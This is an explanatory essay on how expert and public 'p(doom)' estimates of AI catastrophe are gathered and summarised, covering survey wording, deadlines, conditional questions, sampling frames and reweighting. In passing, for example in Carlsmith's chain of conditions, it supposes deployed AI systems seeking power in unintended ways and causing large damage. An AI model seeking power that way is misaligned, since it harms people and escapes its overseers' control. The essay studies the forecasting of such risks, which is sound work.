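# How expert and public estimates of AI doom are aggregated, and why the median can mislead

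## What a doom estimate is and what an aggregate of many claims to show

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. AI researchers, company executives, campaigners and journalists share these estimates in interviews, on social media and in surveys, and the estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his at 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Researchers and campaigners often combine many estimates into a single figure, usually a median. How informative that figure is depends on what kind of estimates go into it.

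### A degree of belief

A p(doom) of 20% describes how confident someone is that AI will cause a catastrophe. Statisticians call this a subjective probability, as opposed to a frequency, which is a ratio anyone can count. A p(doom) can't be a frequency because there are no past cases to count. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, compares the number to a spectator's hunch about a match. A spectator who gives team A a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at odds of 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of p(doom), gives an example of a frequency. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation and test his figure against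 the next year's records.

People state doom estimates as numbers mainly because words are less precise. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she called herself an optimist and said about 15%. Another optimist might mean less than 1%. But a number also looks like a measurement, and the people who give these numbers do not always regard them as measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

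A single percentage also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The player might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three known faces has a star. The evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, because one of the six faces certainly has a star, and allows one as high as 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank. If the player had seen all six faces, the three numbers would be the same. Lohn argues that ignorance far outweighs randomness in the case of AI catastrophe, so two people can both say 25% even if one has solid evidence that splits one to three and the other has very little evidence that happens to split the same way.

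People who estimate the probability of AI doom disagree about what "doom" means. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over society. Many don't say what period their estimate covers.

The term began as an in-joke among rationalists, an online community interested in probability and the risks of AI. L'Express, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces its first use to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. It became widely known in 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. It reached general news in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI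 "could kill all humans"*. Most of the new audience had never seen such an estimate. According to Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas a member of the public compares it with the risk of boarding a plane, which nobody would do if the chance of a crash were one in ten.

### Five answers and the terms for describing them

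Suppose a researcher asks each of twenty people who work on AI for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Five reply, and their answers are 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

The median is the middle answer, here 5%, with as many answers above it as below. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 80 divided by 5, or 16%. The 80th percentile is the value that 80% of the answers do not exceed, here 10%, since four of the five answers lie at or below it. The median is the 50th percentile, and the 25th and 75th percentiles, here 3% and 10%, enclose the middle half of the answers. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher drew the invitations, here the twenty names.

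The median of 5% and the mean of 16% are both correct summaries of the five replies. The mean is about three times the median because of one person's answer. If that person had answered 95%, the mean would have risen to 23% and the median would have stayed at 5%. Neither figure covers the fifteen people who did not reply.

### Four kinds of aggregate

The invented example is a very small *survey of a defined population*. The largest real one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly questioned authors who publish at leading AI venues. The population for the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was people who had published in the previous year at any of five conferences or in one journal. AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The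 advantage of this method is that the list is drawn up before anyone answers, so a reader can check who was on it, work out how many did not respond, and judge whether the list was a sensible one.

Organisers of a *forecasting panel or tournament* recruit fewer people and ask more of them, including dated forecasts, written reasons and sometimes several rounds. Many of these projects include superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts on short-range questions whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought superforecasters and experts together in 2022. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that follows the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts spent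 a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of reasons over the first three waves. People willing to do this much work may not be typical of their field.

The compiler of a *list of public statements* searches interviews, posts and podcasts for estimates by well-known people, rather than surveying anyone. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that the speakers do not share a definition and often leave out the time horizon. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that sorts speakers by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI, includes a similar caution. A list of this sort has no sampling frame. It includes people who are prominent and have volunteered a number, so its median describes only those people.

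The remaining kind is the *composite index or dashboard*, which brings together several groups, sources or indicators. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), online since September 2026, is a dashboard on which a group of AI models forecast catastrophes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the smallest of these catastrophes would kill a thousand people or cost £1 billion, while the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. The models put the probability of the largest below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasts need not match any person's opinion. If the builder of an index merges several sources into one number, the result also depends on the weights. For example, if the 5% from the invented survey is combined with a median of 1% from a second group, equal weights give 3%. If the builder gives the survey three times the weight of the other group, the index rises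 to 4%, even though no respondent has changed their answer.

### What "experts say 5%" can mean

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,321 people answered a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A journalist who writes "experts say 5%" may mean to report what a typical respondent believes, what AI researchers as a profession believe, or how likely the event is. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before it.

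The claim about the typical respondent requires the fewest assumptions. It holds if the respondents understood the question and the researchers recorded and sorted the answers correctly. Even so, "typical" suggests more agreement than Grace and colleagues found, since the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Other respondents in the same survey were asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, so the claim is safe only if it includes the wording of the question.

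To speak for the profession, the journalist needs a sampling frame that covers it and some reason to think that the people who answered resemble those who did not. The answers alone provide neither. In the invented survey, the median of all twenty people lies between the tenth and eleventh answers when they are ranked by size. If the fifteen silent people all hold probabilities below 2%, the median is below 2%, and if they all hold probabilities above 60%, it is above 60%. The five replies exclude neither possibility, so any estimate of the median depends on what one assumes, or can find out, about the other fifteen. ESPAI has an advantage over the invented survey because Grace and colleagues know something about the people they invited. But only 15% of those invited took part, and Grace and colleagues accept that participation could have skewed the results. Their frame also leaves out engineers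 at AI companies who do not publish.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that shows how much a median can depend on who is asked. The organisers put an adapted version of the ESPAI question to people attending a public event on AI existential risk. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. Differences between the surveys may explain part of the gap from the ESPAI median of 5%, since the organisers added a parenthesis to the question and offered bands instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. But the audience had also selected itself, so its median describes the people in the room, not Harvard as a whole, let alone AI researchers. The 5% likewise describes the people who answered ESPAI, and applying it to anyone else requires further argument.

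The claim about the event itself needs the most evidence. Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results would show only what they believe, and the journalist would still have to show that those beliefs are a good guide to what will happen. The difference matters when two groups disagree. Lohn cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. Both figures can be accurate reports of what each group believes, but at least one must be badly wrong as an estimate of the risk.

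Researchers' estimates deserve some weight because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many noisy guesses has been fairly accurate in other settings. This works when the errors point in different directions and cancel, but averaging can't remove an error that all respondents share, which can happen when they all lack the same knowledge, such as whether present safety methods will hold for much more capable systems. The survey answers also seem not very firm, since they varied with how the question was asked. Respondents asked for a probability by fixed years implied an even chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within 34 years, while those asked for a year at fixed probabilities implied 17. Grace and colleagues conclude that such forecasts are one piece of evidence among several and not a reliable guide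 to objective truth.

Cosmos Institute argues that because no observation can correct a p(doom), the number contains no information about the world, and averaging many of them doesn't change that. This seems too strong for extreme estimates with a deadline. Suppose one person gives 95% for extinction by 2030 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives past 2030, the first person had given that outcome a 5% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by about 20 to 1. The objection is strong, however, for the figures that surveys usually produce. If one forecaster had said 5% and another 10%, survival would favour the first by only 95 to 90. Superforecasters do have track records, but they earned them on questions that had precedents and were settled within a short time. The usual way to test forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford notes is unsatisfactory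 when the prediction is everyone's death. He sees some promise in forecasting smaller losses, which people can observe and which might teach them something about larger ones. How well success on the smaller losses would carry over is an open question.

Anyone who builds an aggregate first has to word the question and choose whom to ask, which includes comparing people who work for AI companies, people who do not, and safety specialists. Someone compiling public statements must instead decide what to record and how. The next steps are to calculate a median, combine it with other sources and track it over time. The last step is to judge which decisions the result can support.

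## Wording the question: the event, the deadline, the condition and the answer format

A question about AI doom has to name an event, and it can also set a deadline, attach a condition and specify the answer format. Each of these choices can move the median even if nobody's opinion changes.

### The event

Forecasters in the XPT answered separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant AI killing everyone or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. A post by Hadshar, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters.

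| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A journalist could truthfully report the same experts' p(doom) for 2100 as 3% if "doom" means extinction, or as 12% if it means catastrophe. The ratio between the two figures varies by group and date. For 2100, the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is between five and six times their figure for extinction, and for 2030 it is 100 times.

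ESPAI's event, extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, can't be placed between the two XPT events on a single scale. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision but nobody died, humanity would be disempowered without a catastrophe in the XPT's sense. A catastrophe could also happen without disempowerment, for example if someone used AI to design a virus that killed 15% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt.

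Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the question is broad because she and her colleagues care about any outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She accepts that the answers don't show how much probability respondents give to literal extinction. It may be a small part of the total, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. News headlines left out this distinction and, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

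Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online chart of estimates that people have volunteered in public, distinguishes at least four events that those estimates refer to: AI kills everyone, AI ends or permanently subjugates humanity, people lose control of AI, and things go very badly. A median across all four is not the probability of any one of them.

Events that sound alike can draw very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as evidence of how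 strongly framing affects expert surveys.

### Three versions of ESPAI's doom question

Grace and colleagues also varied the doom question, randomly assigning each respondent one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment.

| Cause and period named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
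| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control version describes a narrower event than the undated version about AI advances, because AI advances could also end humanity in other ways, for instance if a government turned perfectly obedient AI weapons on everyone else. A narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader event that contains it, yet the median for the loss-of-control version was twice as high.

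People who answered both questions coherently could not have produced this result. If the earlier invented answers of 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 60% were answers to the broad question, each person's answer to the narrow question would have to be the same or lower. Three of the five people would still answer 5% or less, so the median could not rise above 5%. The same reasoning holds for any number of respondents, and the mean cannot rise either.

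Nobody in ESPAI answered both versions, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who received the loss-of-control version were more worried to begin with. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points or more between the two means in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The 2022 round also had medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, although only about 150 people answered each version.

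The wording therefore probably affected the answers, but it is less clear why. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may have read the question as conditional, asking how likely extinction would be once humans had lost control. Others may have given rough answers that would have been inconsistent under any wording.

The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents tended to give round numbers, and hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so a small change in the share answering 10% or more could double the median. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of respondents to the undated question about AI advances gave 10% or more, which put the median at 5%. For the loss-of-control version, 51% did, and the median was 10%.

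AI Impacts uses the three versions of the question to argue that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. Grace reasons that this follows if one group's median is at least 5% for all time, another's is at least 5% within 100 years and another's is at least 5% for a narrower cause. The argument requires answers to be consistent across versions, and they are not. The same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version sets the minimum at 10%, but the respondents who were asked the broad question directly had a median of 5%. It seems safer to treat 5% as the answer people tend to give to this kind of question than as a lower bound on what researchers believe.

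### The deadline

Adding "within the next 100 years" left ESPAI's median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points. Most respondents may have expected any disaster within a century, or may have paid little attention to the deadline. The deadline mattered far more in the XPT, where the superforecasters' median for extinction was 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. XPT forecasters gave a probability for each date and so had to consider how the risk would grow, whereas no ESPAI respondent saw both the dated and the undated version.

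Public statements about AI risk use different deadlines, and some give none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two estimates from September 2026 alongside Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no period in the cited interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure is higher than Hubinger's, but if it covers several centuries, Irving may see less risk in the next decade than Hubinger does.

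Dated forecasts are easier to compare as yearly risks. Let P be the probability of doom by 2100 and p the probability in any one year. To reach 2100, humanity has to survive about 75 years in a row, so

1 − P = (1 − p)^75

Globaia applies this formula to the XPT forecasts for extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% leaves a 0.9962 chance of survival. The 75th root of 0.9962 is about 0.99995, so p is about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 a year. The same calculation for the experts' 3% gives a p of about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 a year. For comparison, Globaia gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the tolerated risk of failure for a single existing dam.

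The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but the forecasters did not. At a constant 0.005% a year, the chance of extinction between the tournament in 2022 and 2030 would be about 0.04%, roughly 400 times the superforecasters' estimate. Their medians imply a risk of roughly 0.0015% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.007% a year between 2050 and 2100. The experts' medians imply 0.054% a year in the earlier period and 0.038% in the later one. A single yearly rate hides the fact that the experts expected the yearly risk to be higher before 2050, while the superforecasters expected it to be higher afterwards.

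An undated answer cannot be converted, because the formula needs a number of years. If the respondents behind ESPAI's undated 5% had the next 75 years in mind, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,500. If they had 1,000 years in mind, it would be about 1 in 20,000, the same as the superforecasters' rate. Any constant risk, however small, approaches certainty over a long enough time, so someone who gives 5% for all time must expect the danger to fade. Globaia accordingly does not convert the 10% median it reports from ESPAI's December 2024 round. The 100-year version of the question can be converted. If the risk is constant, 5% over 100 years corresponds to about 3.8% over 75 years, close to the XPT experts' 3%, though ESPAI's question covers a broader event.

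### The condition

Some questions ask respondents to suppose that something happens first, for example "if superintelligence is built" or "if AI is unregulated". The answer is a conditional probability. To get from there to an overall p(doom), one also has to know how likely the condition is and how likely doom is without it:

P(doom) = P(condition) × P(doom if it holds) + P(no condition) × P(doom if it does not hold)

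Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 20% if superintelligence is built this century, thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be, and sees no danger otherwise. Their overall p(doom) is 10%, so recording the conditional 20% as their overall estimate would double it.

Conditions can also form a chain, in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Hadshar quotes an estimate for 2070 by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who gives a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically. If it does, he gives an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to deploy them. He then gives a 40% chance that systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, he gives a 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power and cause damage on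 the scale of a trillion dollars. The chance of all four is about 14%, although the last estimate in the chain is 65%.

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, more than four times the 0.225% the same people had given for AI-caused extinction without the condition. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

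But the event had also changed. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and named no cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives unconditional medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from all the tournament's fields. These are the same as the conditional figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the condition.

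When a question states no condition, respondents still have to make assumptions. Among the reasons XPT teams gave for low forecasts in their written summaries, Hadshar lists successful regulation, the growth of AI safety research, and the expectation that people will see the risk of giving AI control over critical systems and refuse to do it. Forecasters who argued this way had already counted on preventive action. For example, a forecaster who puts doom at 2% if governments regulate AI well and 20% if they do not, and who thinks good regulation is 90% likely, would give an overall estimate of 3.8%. A legislator who cites that figure as a reason not to regulate has misread it, because the same forecaster's estimate without good regulation is 20%.

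The organisers of the Harvard event removed this ambiguity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that they added a parenthesis telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Williams's 70% depends on a similar condition, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he expects regulation or a slowdown.

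ESPAI also included a conditional question, which nearly every respondent answered. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The condition should raise the estimate if only such machines could end humanity, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment. Yet the mean was 9%, far below the 16.2% for the undated question, though the median was again 5%. The format is a likelier cause than different subsamples, since the people who gave the higher answers had also answered the conditional question. It shows respondents four alternatives to disaster and makes them assign a share to each.

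### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a survey connected with the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A full six orders of magnitude below 2% (1 in 50) is 1 in 50 million.

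The institute had changed both the examples and the answer format, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for events like elections, so asking for odds would by itself lower the answers. Another suspected the examples, and suggested separating the two effects by giving some people rare events in percentages and others common events in odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails.

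Experts might not react in the same way. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. One reader replied that even a smaller fall, of three or four orders of magnitude, would make a massive difference to the estimates.

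Grace answers the objection in her FAQ. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, faced with a form that seems to call for a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave far higher figures, and it would be strange if those too stood for tiny probabilities. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to ESPAI's undated question ran from 0% to 70%. Grace adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and the "1-in-X" answers may not be more reliable.

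Her point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The college graduates' median in percentages was also 5% for extinction from any cause, and their answers still fell sharply, so they were probably not rounding up a tiny number. They may have had no settled estimate and taken their cue from the scale and the examples. The evidence from respondents who had thought about the subject is better, though people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it. The experiment gives little reason to believe that AI researchers privately put the risk at one in millions, but more reason to be cautious about polls of people who have never considered the question.

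The format also determines whether an answer includes any information about uncertainty. ESPAI's respondents gave one number each. Kauk put the same undated question to 241 large language models and asked each for a best estimate and a 90% interval. When Kauk moved the models from medium to maximum reasoning, the best estimates hardly changed, but the upper end of the interval rose by 2.7 percentage points, which the best estimates alone would not have shown. The models' answers are not beliefs, and they probably echo published surveys.

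### Predicting what other people will answer

Since the XPT organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to reward accuracy, they used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Each forecaster gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the score. The idea is that people who can tell what well-informed colleagues think may also be better judges of the question itself. Hadshar mentions evidence that the score correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but not enough is known about long-range ones.

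Counting only the forecasters who did best on these scores would make the aggregate much lower. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group.

There are reasons not to do this. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so the score may partly measure how well they know their colleagues. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. The strongest proponents of AI risk in the tournament overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

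A prediction about other people's answers can also be mistaken for a probability, as happened with LEAP. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. A reader objected that they were predicted shares of a vote. An election analyst who expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote may be almost sure that the candidate will win. The institute changed its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

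The two readings coincide only in the special case where the panel is certain to be unanimous, whatever happens. The average share of votes that an expert expects for the rapid scenario then equals the expert's probability for it. If the panel might split, the two numbers can differ. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, will answer 25% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. The LEAP question was about the pace of progress, but a doom question in the same form would have the same defect.

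### Bands, worry scales and open questions

Surveys of the public often don't ask for an exact probability. To make answering easier, the organisers of the Harvard event offered seven bands: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. A person who thinks the risk is one in a million and a person who thinks it is 4% would both tick the lowest band, labelled "very unlikely or impossible". The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would also fall in that band. The organisers replaced each band with its midpoint for their calculations. ESPAI's median of 5% lies at the bottom of the 5–20% band, so the same researchers would have had a median of 12.5% on this form.

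Bands can also exaggerate a change. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median rose by one band after the talk, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them gave the same answer both times.

Worry scales measure concern, not probability. ESPAI respondents rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might rank high because it seems especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that the ratings cannot separate the two. A respondent may be extremely concerned about extinction while giving it a 1% chance, yet only a little concerned about deepfakes they consider certain.

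Asking whether people agree with a statement has a similar drawback, because it produces a share of people, which careless readers can easily mistake for a probability. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but voters could agree whether their p(doom) was 1% or 90%. The same confusion could arise with a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, in which 36% of computational linguistics researchers found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

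Open questions show what comes to mind without prompting. In Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, respondents listed three events that they believed could cause human extinction within 100 years, and the organisation counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) notes the advantage that respondents cannot select a risk they have never heard of, but found the format too slow and expensive for a large survey. The answers can also be hard to interpret when respondents name a cause without explaining it. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents to a poll meant an "act of God" literally.

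AI researchers also appear less worried about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British research programme RAI UK, reports that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. RAI UK regards this as a corrective to media hype, but it is consistent with ESPAI, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

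## Choosing whom to ask and accounting for who answers

Two surveys with the same question can produce different medians because different people answered. Suppose the five members of group A put the probability of doom at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the five members of group B put it at 0%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 10%. Group A's median is 30% and group B's is 5%. If the two groups are pooled, the median depends on how many people come from each.

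| Mix of A to B | Pooled median | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 5% | 10.7% |
| 1:1 | 10% | 17.1% |
| 3:1 | 20% | 23.6% |

In the last row, each answer from group A counts three times and each answer from group B counts once. That makes twenty answers, and the middle two are both 20%, so the median is 20%. That is four times the median in the first row, although the ten people's opinions are the same. The combined median always falls within the range between the two groups' own medians, here 5% to 30%, and the mix of groups determines where.

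The mix of respondents depends on whom researchers invite and on which of those people reply.

### Drawing up the list

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 92% of these people. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

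This kind of sampling frame gives the organisers little discretion over whom to invite. Researchers who publish have the same chance of an invitation whether they dismiss the risk of extinction or worry about it. The drawback is that a doom estimate also depends on things AI researchers don't study, such as how governments would react to warning signs. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's course.

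The median doesn't seem to depend much on which leading venues the survey covers. The 2022 survey went only to authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues added four more venues in 2023 and found that authors from those venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two. The comparison doesn't show what people who publish in none of these venues think.

The Forecasting Research Institute picked the members of its LEAP panel itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 carefully chosen experts from industry, academia and policy. Such a panel can include the policy specialists and company staff whom ESPAI's list misses. But an outsider can't reconstruct it by following a rule, and organisers who wanted more economists or fewer machine-learning professors might have got a different median.

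### Non-response and reweighting

Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 people who think like group A and 1,000 who think like group B. If everyone replied, the median would be 10%. But people in group A find the subject more pressing, so 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of group B. The researcher receives 150 answers from A and 50 from B, a 3:1 mix, and reports a median of 20% instead of 10%. This distortion is called non-response bias.

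The overall response rate in this example is 10%. If only 4% of each group had replied, the mix would have been 1:1 and the median would have been correct. Bias arises when the people who reply hold different opinions from the people who don't. A low response rate leaves more room for this bias but doesn't create it by itself.

If the researcher knows which group each invited person belongs to, *reweighting* can correct for uneven response rates. The researcher weights each answer by its group's share of the invitations divided by that group's share of the replies. Group A received 50% of the invitations and sent 75% of the replies, so each of its answers counts as two-thirds of an answer. Group B received 50% and sent 25%, so each of its answers counts as two. The 150 answers from A now have a total weight of 100, as do the 50 from B. The weighted median, the point that splits the total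 weight in half, is again 10%.

Reweighting works only if the members of each group who replied resemble the members who didn't. If the calmest people in group B had all ignored the invitation, doubling the weight of the other members wouldn't recover the missing opinions. The researcher also needs a trait that is related to opinion and known for everyone on the list, such as where they work, because there is no way to look up how worried each person is.

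### How ESPAI tried to get a fair mix

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Grace and colleagues tried to give people reasons to answer that had nothing to do with their views on AI. They shuffled the list of addresses, then offered payment to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders.

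They kept the invitation vague for the same reason, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. But the emails linked to earlier ESPAI rounds and named the organisers' affiliations, which someone familiar with the AI safety community might recognise. In 2022 Grace had tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, and according to AI Impacts they made no systematic difference to response rates. This is weak evidence, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation and says it was not a careful experiment.

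Very few unconcerned researchers can have started the survey and left in disgust at a question about extinction, though some critics suspected this. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts also considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% all dropped out, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained all skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

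The people who never opened the survey are a bigger worry because there are many more of them. To find out how they differed from respondents, Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and looked up what they could about each person from public sources.

| Group | How often its members took part | Opinions of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as in academia |
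| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5%, against 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment among those with a first degree from Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

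Grace and colleagues publish these comparisons without a reweighted median, but the table allows a good guess at it. People in industry were clearly under-represented, but the medians for industry and academia are both 5%, so any mixture of the two would also have a median of 5%. Giving more weight to researchers from Asia would either leave the median at 5% or raise it. Women made up only about one in ten people in either sample, so correcting for gender would change little.

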